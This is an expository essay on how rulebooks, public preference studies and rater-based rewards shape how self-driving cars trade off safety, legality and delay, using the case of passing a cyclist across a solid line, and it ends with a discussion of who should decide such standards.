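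A less obvious but seemingly more serious problem is that the principles forbid the vehicle to bring anyone new inside the duty-of-care boundary, which is wider than the collision boundary. Suppose the duty of care requires one metre of clearance from an oncoming car, and the vehicle can avoid a pedestrian only by passing that car with 80 centimetres to spare. The principles, read literally, require it to hit the pedestrian, even though swerving would probably hurt nobody. D'Amato and colleagues warn that an overly cautious boundary can rule out useful evasive manoeuvres, but a smaller boundary would make such cases rarer without eliminating them. The principles also include no rule for choosing whom to avoid when two people step out at once and the vehicle can miss only one.

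Strict compliance also causes delays in ordinary traffic, where human drivers sometimes break rules to keep moving. D'Amato and colleagues want developers who consider a rule pointless to take it up with regulators, which is more transparent than letting each company choose which laws to follow. This is a good argument for making the car wait behind the cyclist doing 12 mph until the law changes. Their claim that developers need no "endless philosophical debate" is harder to accept, because people in the workshops disagreed about how much risk is unreasonable.

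### Extracting rules from handbooks

Driving handbooks already contain hundreds of rules, so researchers have tried to convert them automatically. In *Semi-Automated Synthesis of Driving Rules*, Ortiz Barbosa, Gilpin and Cardenas searched handbooks from American and Australian states for sentences with words such as "if" and "then", and had a program turn each into a condition and an action. Of the 708 rules it produced, 169 were correct, and the researchers had to fix the other 539 by hand.

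Some errors were dangerous. One handbook tells drivers to continue through an intersection if they are already in it when they see an emergency vehicle. The program dropped the condition about the emergency vehicle, leaving a rule to continue through any intersection. It also missed diagrams and lists of exceptions, such as the one in Ohio's handbook that begins "Drive on the right half of the roadway except:". The cyclist example depends on exceptions, so the program would be little help there. Today's language models would probably parse the sentences better, but the extracted rules mostly describe situations in words, and a model couldn't extract numbers that a handbook doesn't contain.

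Extraction also leaves the rules unranked. In *DriveCombo*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models that handle both text and images can resolve conflicts between rules. They split official manuals and traffic codes from five countries into rules that each link one situation to one action. They paired rules about the same action and counted a pair as a conflict if one required the action and the other prohibited it, or, for speed limits, if no speed satisfied both. From these they built about 70,000 multiple-choice questions with scenes from a driving simulator.

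The best of 14 models, GPT-5 pro, answered 87% of questions about single rules correctly but only 44% of those about conflicts, where guessing would score 25%. Extra training on the benchmark's own material brought the best smaller model to 60%. Thirty human drivers scored above 98% on a sample from each level. The models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but the answer key will matter for longer than the scores. For conflicts, Ma and colleagues derive the correct answer from a fixed order:

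1. Pedestrian safety
2. Making way for emergency vehicles
3. Instructions from officers at the scene
4. Traffic lights
5. Traffic signs
6. Road markings
7. Right of way between road users
8. Defensive driving
9. Emergency exceptions

The human scores suggest that most of the answers are uncontroversial. But the priority order cites Chinese traffic law, while the questions also cover countries such as the United States and Japan. It also doesn't mention delay or cyclists. If leaving room for a cyclist counts as defensive driving, it ranks below road markings, and a car that had to choose would pass the cyclist at 0.7 metres rather than cross a line. If cyclists belong with pedestrians at the top, the car would cross the line.

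### What a written order guarantees

Censi and colleagues prove that a rulebook's comparisons, unlike majority votes, cannot form a cycle. The same scores always lead to the same preference. They also prove that developers can rank unranked rules, merge rules of equal rank or add new rules at the bottom without reversing any existing strict preference. If a national rulebook prefers crossing to squeezing past, a company that makes only these changes cannot program its cars to prefer squeezing past.

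The guarantee applies to the scores, so its value depends on the measurements and thresholds used to calculate them. Under strict priority, even a small measurement error can change what the car does. If a sensor measures a gap of 1.5 metres as 1.49, a compliant pass appears to violate the clearance rule by a centimetre, and the car will wait behind the cyclist indefinitely rather than pass. The guarantee also doesn't establish whether a threshold is suitable, since a rulebook with a minimum gap of half a metre would be just as consistent as one with 1.5 metres.

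Consistency also does not show that the list is complete. NuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules in 2019, for a limited area of operation. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals". A missing rule may also belong near the top, and adding it later can reverse earlier choices. If nobody thought of a child's trailer behind a bicycle, the car will measure its gap to the cyclist and consistently pass too close to the trailer.

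Most people may reject an order of rules even if it is consistent. For example, a rulebook can put the rule against crossing a solid line above or below the rule against causing delay without contradiction. To find out which order the public prefers, researchers have to compare the choices each order produces with the choices people make.

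## Testing written rules against public choices

To test written rules against public choices, specialists first write the rules and rank them. Members of the public, who don't see the rules, watch pairs of drives through the same everyday traffic situation and pick the drive they think is better in each pair. An analyst then applies the rules to the same pairs and counts how often they select the drive that most people picked, which random guessing would do half the time.

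### The Reasonable Crowd

Researchers had already used people's preferences between trajectories to learn weights for planners. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) used such preferences to test a finished rulebook in *The Reasonable Crowd*, and later tests of this kind build on their work. Most of the team worked at Motional, a self-driving car company.

They made 576 simulated drives through 92 scenarios, building some by hand and selecting others from the output of a traffic simulator. The scenarios were meant to force trade-offs, so the driving was often poor. The average drive broke four of the rulebook's 14 rules, and about one pair in seven included a collision. The simulation had only two small maps, constant sunshine, and other road users who never reacted to the car. It had no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, so the data can't be used to determine how a car should pass a cyclist.

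The researchers recruited 65 annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each annotator watched two videos at a time and picked the one with the more reasonable driving. They made 40,560 judgements of 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair. Annotators needed a good record on the site and more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, and had to pass a test on easy pairs. These conditions probably made the answers more careful, but they excluded people who don't drive, and in the British workshops non-drivers wanted stricter rules than drivers did.

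The researchers scored each drive using the Bradley–Terry model, in which people choose a drive with score p over one with score q with probability p / (p + q). Scores of 3 and 1, for example, mean that 75% of people would choose the first drive. A program finds the scores that best fit all the judgements, and the drive with the higher score counts as the group's choice.

The specialists wrote their rulebook without seeing this data. The rule against hitting pedestrians ranks highest, followed by the rules against hitting vehicles and leaving the road. Keeping clear of pedestrians comes next, then driving on the correct side and keeping clear of vehicles. The speed limit and lane keeping are near the bottom. As in the cyclist example, the better of two drives is the one that does better on the highest-ranked rule where they differ.

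The rulebook did not rank one drive above the other in 118 pairs, mostly because one drive came too close to a vehicle on the left and the other to a vehicle on the right, and the specialists had not ranked the rules against these two violations. On the other pairs, it matched the group's choice 78.9% of the time. The researchers filled the gaps with a small decision tree, a flowchart of questions about which rules each drive broke. They trained it on the annotators' choices. They also trained several models to replace the whole rulebook, and tested each on scenarios left out of its training. All of them used the same 14 violation scores.

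| Model | All pairs | Closest pairs (up to a 60–40 split) | Most one-sided pairs (beyond 90–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook, with a decision tree for gaps | 78.4% | 57.4% | 86.8% |
| Decision tree alone | 76.4% | 56.5% | 86.4% |
| Logistic regression (adds up weighted violations) | 79.1% | 54.3% | 90.4% |
| Random forest (a vote among many decision trees) | 82.3% | 60.9% | 93.3% |

The median annotator agreed with the group's choice on 84.1% of pairs. The random forest agreed almost as often, and the rulebook's agreement rate was about four percentage points below the forest's. But anyone can see why the rulebook ranks one drive above another, which is hard to do with a random forest.

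The percentages also count every mistake equally. In one pair of drives, the car hits a pedestrian in one and another vehicle in the other, and 29 of 34 annotators thought hitting the vehicle was more reasonable. The rulebook ranked the two drives the same way because hitting a pedestrian breaks its top rule. The random forest and the logistic regression both selected the drive that hit the pedestrian. A developer could sensibly give up four points of accuracy to avoid such errors.

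### What the annotators' choices revealed about the rules

The rulebook, even with the decision tree's help, got about 13% of the most one-sided pairs wrong, which is roughly 100 of 763. These pairs are the best place to look for faulty rules, since a vote of 14 to 0 is very unlikely to be an accident. Helou and colleagues discuss several problems that the data exposed:

- **A clearance threshold that was too strict.** In one pair, the car either changed lanes to give more room to pedestrians off the road or kept its lane and broke the clearance rule. All 14 annotators preferred the car that kept its lane.
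- **Too little weight on speed.** In another pair, 33 of 34 annotators chose the slower of two drives past a pedestrian on the road, although the rule counted it as the worse violation. The researchers concluded that the required clearance should increase more steeply with speed.
- **Missing rules.** The rulebook had no rules on comfort or on giving way to someone on a pedestrian crossing.
- **An order that was too rigid.** All 14 annotators preferred a car that strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road to one that came far too close to a vehicle on its right. The rulebook selected the other drive, because keeping to the correct side ranks above clearance. The researchers suggest ignoring violations of a higher rule when they are below a threshold learned from data.

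The last pair is the study's closest match to the case of the cyclist and the solid line. It suggests that drivers would rather see a car cross over a little than squeeze past, but it involved a vehicle instead of a cyclist, and only 14 people judged it.

Developers who correct rules in this way need to decide which parts of the rules public choices may change. Censi and colleagues propose learning thresholds such as the minimum clearance from data while ranking the safety rules highest, and argue that even malicious data could not then compromise safety. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) fit weights to people's pairwise choices while respecting a fixed priority order of traffic rules (*A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*). They tried this in a small study with a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing.

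Fixing the order of the rules protects road users less than it seems to. If people's choices reduced the minimum gap for passing a cyclist from 1.5 metres to 0.7, the rule against collisions would still rank first, but the car would pass much closer.

### A second rulebook on the same data

In 2026, Chang and colleagues tested a new rulebook on the Reasonable Crowd data. Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn worked on both projects and on the original rulebooks paper. The new rulebook's 19 rules can be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways, so the team sorted them into groups and ranked the groups. Safety-critical rules come first, then rules about keeping to the road, then safety-enhancing rules such as clearance. Next are rules that make the car easier for others to understand, then precautionary rules. The team left out progress and comfort because of limitations in the data.

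This hierarchical rulebook matched the group's choice 80.9% of the time without training. The researchers then tuned the thresholds one rule at a time, starting from the top because higher rules decide more comparisons. This raised the match rate to 81.8% with the same training and test split as the original study.

The researchers also searched for the best order of groups in each scenario separately, always keeping the safety-critical group first. Agreement rose to about 86%, but they describe no test of these orders on fresh data. The average scenario has only 18 pairs, and the four remaining groups can be ordered in 24 ways. Picking the order that best fits so few pairs will raise agreement even when the differences between orders are just noise.

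In one scenario from this search, several pedestrians walk up close to the car, and the default rulebook favours a sudden manoeuvre, such as a lane change, to get more clearance. Most annotators preferred the car to hold its course, so the best rule order for this scenario ranks easily understood behaviour above clearance. Chang and colleagues add that responsibility may also matter, because the pedestrians closed the gap.

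The annotators gave no reasons, so a third possible explanation is that the clearance threshold was too large, as in the lane-change example above. A new pair of videos in which the pedestrians stand still at the same distance could help to separate these explanations. Responsibility could not be the reason if people still wanted the car to hold its course, but it probably was if they now wanted the car to move over.

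The wording of a rule also affected the results. When the researchers required only the centre of the car, instead of the whole car, to be on the correct side of the road, the rulebook's choice changed in 69 pairs and its agreement fell from 81% to 79%. Using a different method to classify other vehicles as in front, on the left or on the right changed the choice in only 23 pairs, but it changed which rule decided the choice in 251. So a rulebook can match the public's choice for a reason the public may not share.

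### Twenty-one people and seven scenes

Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues reported a much smaller test in *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (October 2026). They used perception software to turn recordings of real streets into simplified overhead pictures, and drew two trajectories in each of seven scenes. Their ranking puts avoiding collisions and pavements first, then finishing close to a target, then taking a short path. Twenty-one participants watched the trajectories as short videos and chose between them.

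The ranking matched 124 of 146 individual votes, or 84.9%. It selected the majority's choice in all seven scenes, so no rule that gives one answer per scene could have matched more votes. The percentage is higher than any result in the Reasonable Crowd study, but that study counted the group's choices instead of individual votes. By that measure, the ranking would score 100%.

With so few participants, even some of the majorities are uncertain. In the scene with a cyclist, 13 of 20 people chose the trajectory that avoided a collision, so the share in a wider population could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. The scenes also never forced a choice between safety and reaching the target, so ranking the target above safety gives the same 84.9% agreement. The choices do support ranking both above a short path, at least for these participants. Putting path length ahead of the target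 reduced agreement to 72.6%.

The other seven people in the cyclist scene chose the trajectory that hit the cyclist. Nobody had chosen to hit a car, and only one person had chosen to hit a pedestrian. Pohl and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that the cyclist was hard to see in the simplified picture.

### Reading a mismatch

A rulebook may not need changing when the public disagrees with it. The cyclist scene shows that the picture may be the problem, and there are two other possible explanations besides a bad rule.

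| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The picture hid something | Ask viewers what happened, then show the scene from another angle |
| Viewers overlooked a hazard | Explain the hazard to a random half of a new group and compare their choices |
| The rule is wrong | Vary one detail to find where choices switch, correct the rule, and test it on new scenes |
| Values differ | Ask for reasons, repeat the question later, and compare groups such as drivers and cyclists |

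Suppose a rule requires the car to see 200 metres of empty road before it passes a cyclist. The car can see only 150 metres, so it waits behind a cyclist doing 9 mph. Suppose also that in a test, 18 of 24 viewers prefer the drive in which the car crosses the line and passes.

If viewers misread the scene, the analyst can learn little about the rule from their answers, so it makes sense to check their understanding of the scene first. The analyst can ask them how far ahead the road was visible and how fast the cyclist was going. Helou and colleagues warn that their videos did not always show clearly whether a collision had occurred, and that speed and comfort are hard to judge in a simulation.

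Viewers who saw the scene correctly may still have underestimated the danger. By the earlier calculation, the car would meet an oncoming vehicle that started about 145 metres away, so a view of 150 metres leaves almost no margin. The analyst can explain this to half of a new group. If far fewer people in that half than in the other choose to pass, the first group probably overlooked the hazard, and the rule should stay. Showing them a head-on crash instead would be a poor check, because it would deter nearly anyone from passing, however unlikely the crash was.

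If informed viewers still want to pass, the analyst can show the same manoeuvre with views of 150, 170, 190 and 210 metres. If most people wait at 150 metres and pass at 170, the 200-metre requirement may be too strict for a single cyclist. The analyst can then lower it and test the new figure on other roads, because testing it on the same videos would show only that it fits the answers used to set it.

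Finally, viewers may fully understand the danger and accept a smaller safety margin than the specialists did. No further measurement can show which margin is right, but the analyst can find out whether the disagreement is firm and whether the people who would accept the risk would also bear it.

All these checks are easier if people explain their choices. Helou and colleagues recommend asking for a comment after every pair. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), a paper on training AI with human feedback, describes a survey about self-driving cars in which participants had to state their confidence and give a reason for each choice before seeing the next pair.

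### Why 100% agreement is the wrong target

Some of the group's choices owe a lot to chance. If 55% of all drivers would prefer one drive, a majority of a random sample of 25 drivers will still prefer the other about 31% of the time. A rulebook that matched every choice the group made would reproduce some of these chance results. It would also copy the public's mistakes, including any choice of a drive with a collision that viewers couldn't see.

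Chang and colleagues attribute much of their rulebook's 20% disagreement with the group's choices to differences between people, noting that the median annotator agreed with the group 84% of the time. These differences do make close results unreliable, but a model could still score above 84%. One that always predicted the group's choice would score 100%, even though individual annotators sometimes disagreed with the group.

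Measured agreement with human choices also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a widely used driving score that combines rules on matters such as collisions, lane keeping and progress. The researchers deliberately picked pairs where the score might conflict with human judgement, and it matched only 41.4% of 1,166 choices, below the 50% expected by chance. All the choices came from the paper's main author, and nobody checked whether other people would agree.

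Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, removed pairs from this set in which neither drive seemed clearly better, because forcing a choice between equally reasonable drives adds noise. The same driving score was 56.5% accurate on the remaining 862 pairs. Removing pairs cannot explain the whole increase, because accuracy would have risen only to about 56.0% even if the score had been wrong on all 304 discarded pairs. The two teams must have differed in something else as well, perhaps in how they calculated the score.

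Discarding unclear pairs is reasonable when both drives are equally good, but it can remove real conflicts of values and make a rulebook look more popular than it is. It is safer to keep the close pairs and publish their results separately, as Helou and colleagues did. A developer can then concentrate on the pairs where people clearly favored one drive, and try to explain every case where the rulebook chose the other. If all 14 people who judged a pair reject the rulebook's choice, either the rule needs changing or someone should be able to explain what those people missed.

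## Rating drives to train systems that learn

When people reject how a written rule makes a car drive, a developer can find the rule and change it. This is much harder when a neural network controls the car. Many newer systems are end-to-end, meaning a network takes in camera images and outputs a trajectory. Training adjusts millions of numbers inside the network, and no single one sets a minimum gap for cyclists. The car's behavior behind a cyclist depends on the drives it learned to imitate and on how people rated its own drives or similar ones.

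Choosing which drives to imitate already sets norms. *DriveAction* (2025), a benchmark for driving networks, takes its correct answers from what real drivers did, after human checkers have removed illegal behaviour, "including actions like crossing solid lane markings". In Britain, it can be lawful to cross a solid line to pass a cyclist doing 9 mph. A checker who removed every solid-line crossing would discard these lawful passes too, and a network trained on the remaining drives would have no examples of them.

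*Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) takes its examples from moments when a human took over from the system. It sorts these takeovers into six classes, such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative". Drivers thus show the limits of acceptable driving, although human inspectors can change the definitions.

### How comparisons become a reward

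Imitation teaches a network what people did, but not how much worse the alternatives would have been. Ratings can supply this information. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of drives, and a reward model learns from their choices to score each drive. The driving network then tries out manoeuvres, and training adjusts it to score higher.

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula from the Reasonable Crowd study, rewritten for rewards (R) that can be negative:

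P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

Suppose the model gives crossing the line a reward of 1.2 and waiting behind the cyclist a reward of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the formula predicts that 69% of raters will prefer crossing. If 80 out of 100 raters prefer crossing, training widens the difference to about 1.39, which makes the predicted share 80%. A driving network that maximises this reward will then cross every time, although a fifth of the raters preferred waiting.

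*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that only the difference between the two rewards matters. Rewards of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same 69%. The comparison therefore doesn't show that either drive was acceptable, and the better of two dangerous passes can earn a high reward.

*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) calculates a drive's reward by adding up the rewards for each moment of it. If the model learns to deduct 0.02 for each second behind a cyclist, a 40-second wait lowers the drive's reward by 0.8. An engineer set the penalty for each second of delay in the weighted planner described earlier, but this model learns the penalty and can vary it from scene to scene.

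The wording of the question affects the reward too. *The Ethical Decision Head* has annotators pick the more ethically appropriate drive, whereas the Reasonable Crowd annotators picked the more reasonable one. Some people would probably call it reasonable to pass a cyclist at 12 mph across a solid line, but hesitate to call it ethical. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such labels are judgements annotators make under particular instructions and often under time pressure.

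### How Waymo's raters score a drive

Raters can also give scores instead of comparing pairs. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, describe a public dataset from Waymo with 4,021 short recordings of rare situations, such as debris on the road or a cyclist losing control. Trained raters scored possible trajectories as follows:

1. The rater watches the recording and picks the moment when the vehicle has to make an important decision.
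2. Software generates up to 64 possible trajectories for the next five seconds and narrows them down, usually to fewer than 12.
3. The rater selects three that differ in kind, at least one of which must be appropriate driving.
4. The rater scores each of the three from 0 to 10.

Every trajectory starts with 10 points. It loses 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficient progress. Deductions add up, and raters may take off more when a trajectory has several faults. The best of the three trajectories never scored below 6, which Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for safe and feasible driving.

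These deductions produce an odd ranking in the cyclist example. Crossing the line on a clear road to pass a cyclist doing 12 mph is safe but illegal, so it scores 8. Squeezing past at 0.7 metres is unsafe, and it also scores 8 if the rater finds no other fault. Waiting scores 9 if the rater considers it inefficient. Under a rulebook that ranks clearance above road markings, crossing the line would be better than squeezing past. Read literally, the guideline would even give 8 to a trajectory that hits someone but has no other fault. Raters presumably deduct far more for a collision, but the paper mentions extra deductions only for combinations of faults.

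Five seconds is also too short for this case. The driving instructor's pass took 6.6 seconds, so a five-second trajectory would end with the car still on the wrong side of the road. If the car was waiting, the trajectory would look the same whether it then waited another 5 seconds or another 40.

Waymo uses the scores to grade other driving systems. Xu and colleagues compare a system's trajectory with the three rated ones after three seconds and after five. At 25 mph, the system gets a rated trajectory's full score if its position is within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways of that trajectory after three seconds, and within 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. The tolerances are smaller at lower speeds. Outside them the score drops steeply, and a 10 falls to the minimum of 4 once the error exceeds the tolerance by about 40%. The system gets the best result from any of the three trajectories,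 averaged over the two times.

Suppose the raters give 10 to a trajectory that passes 1.5 metres from a cyclist at 25 mph. A system that takes the same path 0.8 metres closer leaves only 0.7 metres, but it is within both tolerances and also gets 10. It would get 10 even if the raters had scored that closer path as an 8, because only the best match counts. Xu and colleagues took the tolerances from an earlier Waymo dataset, which was mainly for predicting how road users will move.

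Waymo published the scores for 479 recordings and withheld others to rank the entries in a 2025 competition. Poutine, the highest-scoring system that Xu and colleagues discuss, was trained with the rater-based score as its reward and reached 7.99. AutoVLA, which was rewarded for staying close to the recorded drive, reached 7.56. Xu and colleagues mainly credit the choice of reward for Poutine's larger gain from reinforcement learning. But the systems also differed in their training data, and a third system reached 7.74 without reinforcement learning. By using the rater-based score as the reward, Poutine's developers trained it to satisfy the guideline, including the tolerance that lets a car pass a cyclist at 0.7 metres.

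### The pairs a second team removed

DriveCritic tested a rule-based driving score with only one annotator, who had over five years of research experience in automated driving. Song and colleagues found their test cases by applying the score to drives by trained human operators. These drives scored almost perfectly on safety but lost points on lane keeping and progress. The score gives zero for lane keeping if a car is more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds, even if the car is going round a stopped vehicle.

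The team paired each human drive with an alternative. In 663 test pairs, one drive kept to its lane better and the other made more progress. The annotator preferred the human drive in 608 of them (92%), including cases where the driver had moved over to keep going or had held back. In the other 503 pairs, the drives differed mainly in progress, and the human drive was always slower. The annotator preferred the human drive in 304 of these (60%).

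Song and colleagues labelled the 4,564 training pairs without having a person judge each one. In the first kind of pair, they assumed that the human drive was better. For the second kind, they had GPT-5, an AI model from OpenAI, choose the better drive by following instructions based on the annotator's guideline. GPT-5 agreed with the annotator on 82% of the test pairs. One researcher's sense of when a car is too slow therefore shaped 1,938 training labels. The team suggests that the model trained on these labels could guide the training of driving systems.

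Sun and colleagues removed 304 of these test pairs as unclear when they reused the data for *DriveJudge*. In their example, one car creeps forward while the other stays still, and both are safe. They argue that training on such pairs may teach a system unstable preferences. Removing a pair improves the data if the annotator would have answered differently a week later.

The published figures also suggest that the annotator preferred the human drive in all 304 of the removed pairs. Sun and colleagues tested a simple measure that selects whichever drive is closer to the recorded human one. Each pair includes the human drive itself, so the measure should always select that. It matched the annotator's choice in 70.53% of the 862 remaining pairs, or 608. In the original set it would have matched in 912, and the difference of 304 is exactly the number of pairs removed.

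That is also the number of progress-only pairs in which the annotator preferred the slower drive. The simplest explanation is that these are the pairs Sun and colleagues removed. If so, the faster drive is the right answer in all 199 remaining progress-only pairs, and a measure that always rewards progress would get them all right. But whether the car stays still or creeps forward might matter a good deal to a pedestrian about to step into the road. Sun and colleagues don't mention this pattern and may not have intended it.

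When a rater likes two drives equally, a team can keep the pair without forcing a choice. *RENEW* (2026) describes giving such a pair a label of 0.5, which trains the reward model to bring the two drives' rewards together. If several raters judge each pair, the team could also record how many preferred each drive.

### Whether raters trust the car

A rater who prefers a bold manoeuvre may be assuming that the car can perform it reliably. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* tested whether such beliefs change people's choices. The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. One group watched a video of a car that obeyed the law, avoided obstacles and overtook a slower car, another watched a video of a car drifting across lanes and crashing, and the third saw no video.

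Everyone then compared 15 pairs of simulated drives and said how strongly they preferred one. Both drives in each pair were legal, but one saved time and the other was more cautious. In one pair, the car overtook a slow vehicle on a single-lane road in one drive and stayed behind it in the other.

Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention and quality checks, and the researchers analysed 46 from each group. People who had seen the crash leaned more towards the cautious drives than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. Its Cliff's delta of 0.31 means that a random person from the crash group would be more cautious than a random person from the good-driving group about two times in three, counting ties as half. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either.

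The researchers used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence, so the effect on hesitant raters is unknown. Watching a crash might also make people more cautious about driving in general, so beliefs about this particular car may not have caused the difference. In support of their explanation, the researchers report that participants who had seen the crash wrote less favourably about the car's abilities.

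It makes sense for raters to take the car's abilities into account. A driving instructor might tell a nervous learner to stay behind a cyclist whom an experienced driver could safely pass. Problems arise when raters misjudge those abilities. The researchers simulated this with an agent that crossed a grid with a cliff and sometimes moved at random. They trained it on choices by simulated raters who made different assumptions about how often it moved at random. Accurate assumptions gave the best results at three of the four levels of randomness. At the two highest levels, raters who assumed perfect control taught the agent to walk too close to the cliff.

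The researchers recommend showing raters a representative sample of the system's current driving, including its failures. A company that showed only its best clips could push the ratings towards bolder driving, perhaps without meaning to.

### Rules inside the guideline

For their own dataset, Sun and colleagues asked annotators whether the driving in a clip was reasonable in its context. They approved of a car that crossed a double yellow line to get round a stopped truck, but rejected one that drove in the opposite lane "too long". When annotators approved of a drive that scored badly on lane keeping, the team labelled the lane-keeping rule irrelevant to that scene. The system learns from these labels when to ignore a rule, so it can pick up exceptions that nobody has written down.

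Its prompt for an AI model also contains a small rulebook with some explicit priorities. Under these rules, collision checks are always critical when other road users or obstacles are visible, but lane keeping can be too strict when a car moves over out of courtesy.

*DriveReward* (2026) uses an AI model to rate trajectories. When the model checks for traffic violations, it gives 0 for running a red light and 0.5 for crossing a solid line. A car in Britain would therefore lose half the mark for crossing a solid line to pass a cyclist doing 9 mph, even where British law allows it.

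| Source | Who judges | What happens to a drive that crosses a solid line |
|---|---|---|
| *DriveAction* | Human checkers | They remove it as illegal |
| *DriveReward* | An AI model | It gets 0.5 out of 1 |
| Xu and colleagues | Trained raters | It loses 2 points out of 10 if the crossing is illegal |
| Sun and colleagues | Human annotators | It can be reasonable, for example to get round a stopped truck |

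A developer who trains a system on one of these sources also adopts its answer to the solid-line question. In each case, a company or research team wrote the guideline. The choices in it matter as much as those in a rulebook, but they are harder to trace because no one can find the guideline by inspecting the finished network. Even someone who has read the guideline can't be sure how the network will apply it to a new road.

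Publishing the guideline still helps. Song and colleagues complained that Waymo's score had no public rubric, so nobody could tell what separated a 7 from an 8. The point deductions in Xu and colleagues' paper partly address this complaint, although an 8 can still mean one dangerous act, one illegal act or two minor faults.

### Who the raters are

Far less is public about the raters than about the systems they help to train. Xu and colleagues call their raters trained and expert, but don't report their number, occupations or country, or how often they agreed. Sun and colleagues don't describe their annotators. They also write that an AI model labelled the DriveCritic pairs and humans verified them, but Song and colleagues say their main author labelled the whole test set.

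The study of raters' beliefs gives more detail about its participants, most of whom had many years of driving experience. The Reasonable Crowd annotators also had to be experienced drivers, but neither study required participants to drive for a living.

None of these papers identifies any rater as a professional driver, though some of Waymo's raters may be. Song and colleagues did use drives by professionals, who were trained operators. A system can imitate their driving, but other people decide which of their manoeuvres were good.

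## Dividing the decisions between the public and professionals

A company that writes a rating guideline decides how to weigh a cyclist's safety against a passenger's time, and neither the cyclist nor the oncoming driver has a say. Training the raters better would not resolve this objection, because it is about who has the right to decide.

### A say for the people at risk

The main argument for asking the public is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Tennant and colleagues also want a more democratic debate about the rules for self-driving cars because, in the twentieth century, new rules favoured cars over other road users, often after little debate.

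Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, considers the argument that a machine should act on society's combined ethical views severely limited, because no single combined view exists. The result of combining people's views depends on standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). Designers have to settle all three before they ask anyone. They can't leave standing to a vote, because somebody would first have to decide who votes on it. For example, American women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

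Baum uses vehicle speed as one example. Driving faster saves the occupants time, while driving slower saves energy, which benefits almost everyone else. He cites a study in which energy use per mile varied by 13% depending on how the vehicle was programmed. If a car learns its speed from its occupants, only they have standing in the decision. Likewise, cyclists would have no standing if a car learned how to pass them from its passengers' ratings.

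Baum also examines the claim that crowds make better decisions than individuals. Testing this requires a standard of "better" that doesn't come from the crowd itself. In driving, part of that standard exists, because researchers could check how well a crowd predicts which passes end in a collision. But no such check exists for whether a cyclist's safety is worth five minutes of delay.

Baum thinks these problems strengthen the case for designers choosing an ethical view themselves. That doesn't seem to follow, because he acknowledges that when one person builds an ethical view into a machine, only that person has standing. A survey at least gives cyclists some standing, even if its way of counting them is debatable.

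### Screening what people prefer

Public preferences can also be prejudiced or ill-informed. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, point out that many people would probably rather save members of their own ethnic group, and that no policymaker should act on this preference, however strong. But they reject leaving the matter to moral theory, because the main theories disagree and rest partly on the intuitions of a few philosophers, who are also susceptible to framing effects. In a democracy, public support also counts in a policy's favour.

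They propose a procedure that uses public preferences without simply obeying them:

1. Researchers collect preferences and screen them, discarding answers that depend on wording or mood, or that come from an unrepresentative group.
2. Where possible, citizens' juries discuss the issues and the reasons behind people's answers.
3. Policymakers and specialists compare the remaining preferences with the main ethical theories. The more theories support a preference, the more it should count.

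Savulescu and colleagues apply this to the Moral Machine results. The preference for saving women fails because it conflicts with Kantian, utilitarian and contractualist ethics. (Contractualists ask what people would choose if they didn't know whether they would be the man or the woman.) Saving the young has utilitarian support but conflicts with the Kantian principle of equal treatment that the German ethics commission followed.

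Their screening was too lenient, though. They judge the data robust partly because no demographic group reversed any of the preferences. But the preference for women mostly disappeared when Bigman and Gray let people choose equal treatment, so a stricter test of the question would have removed that preference before philosophers were involved.

They also admit that they have no ready method for handling a widespread preference that some theories support and others reject. Many ordinary driving decisions involve such preferences. A utilitarian might let a car cross the line if the total time saved is large enough, while a Kantian might object to endangering an oncoming driver for other people's convenience. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum (a different Baum) and Slavkovik distinguish two tasks that are easy to confuse here. Weighing safety against delay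 is moral aggregation, while combining the views of cyclists and drivers is social aggregation, the only one of the two that a fair vote accomplishes.

Professional drivers can't settle whether a risk is acceptable either, because that depends on what people are willing to bear. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission made a similar point in their joint report of January 2022. On the usual definition, something is safe if people judge its risks acceptable, and they accept risks less readily when the risks are new or imposed on them. The developer Mobileye told the commissions that a vehicle is safest if it never leaves the garage.

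### How Britain chose its standard

The commissions had asked which of three standards automated vehicles should meet. The table lists them from the most to the least demanding.

| Standard | Support among 89 responses |
|---|---|
| As safe as a competent and careful human driver | 22 |
| As safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident | 5 |
| Safer overall than the average human driver | 24 |
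| A variation or another approach | 38 |

Experts disagreed about how safe automated vehicles should be. Several developers warned that too high a standard would delay the benefits of the technology, and the carmakers' trade association said the delay would cause needless casualties. Insurers and the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents wanted the standard to be a competent and careful driver. The Institute of Highway Engineers wanted at least 75% fewer casualties per kilometre. Cycling UK proposed that a vehicle should never drive in a way that would lose a learner points in a driving test.

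The Law Commissions concluded that the choice required political judgement and belonged with ministers. They also said that automated vehicles should not increase the risk to any group, such as cyclists, even if the vehicles were safer overall.

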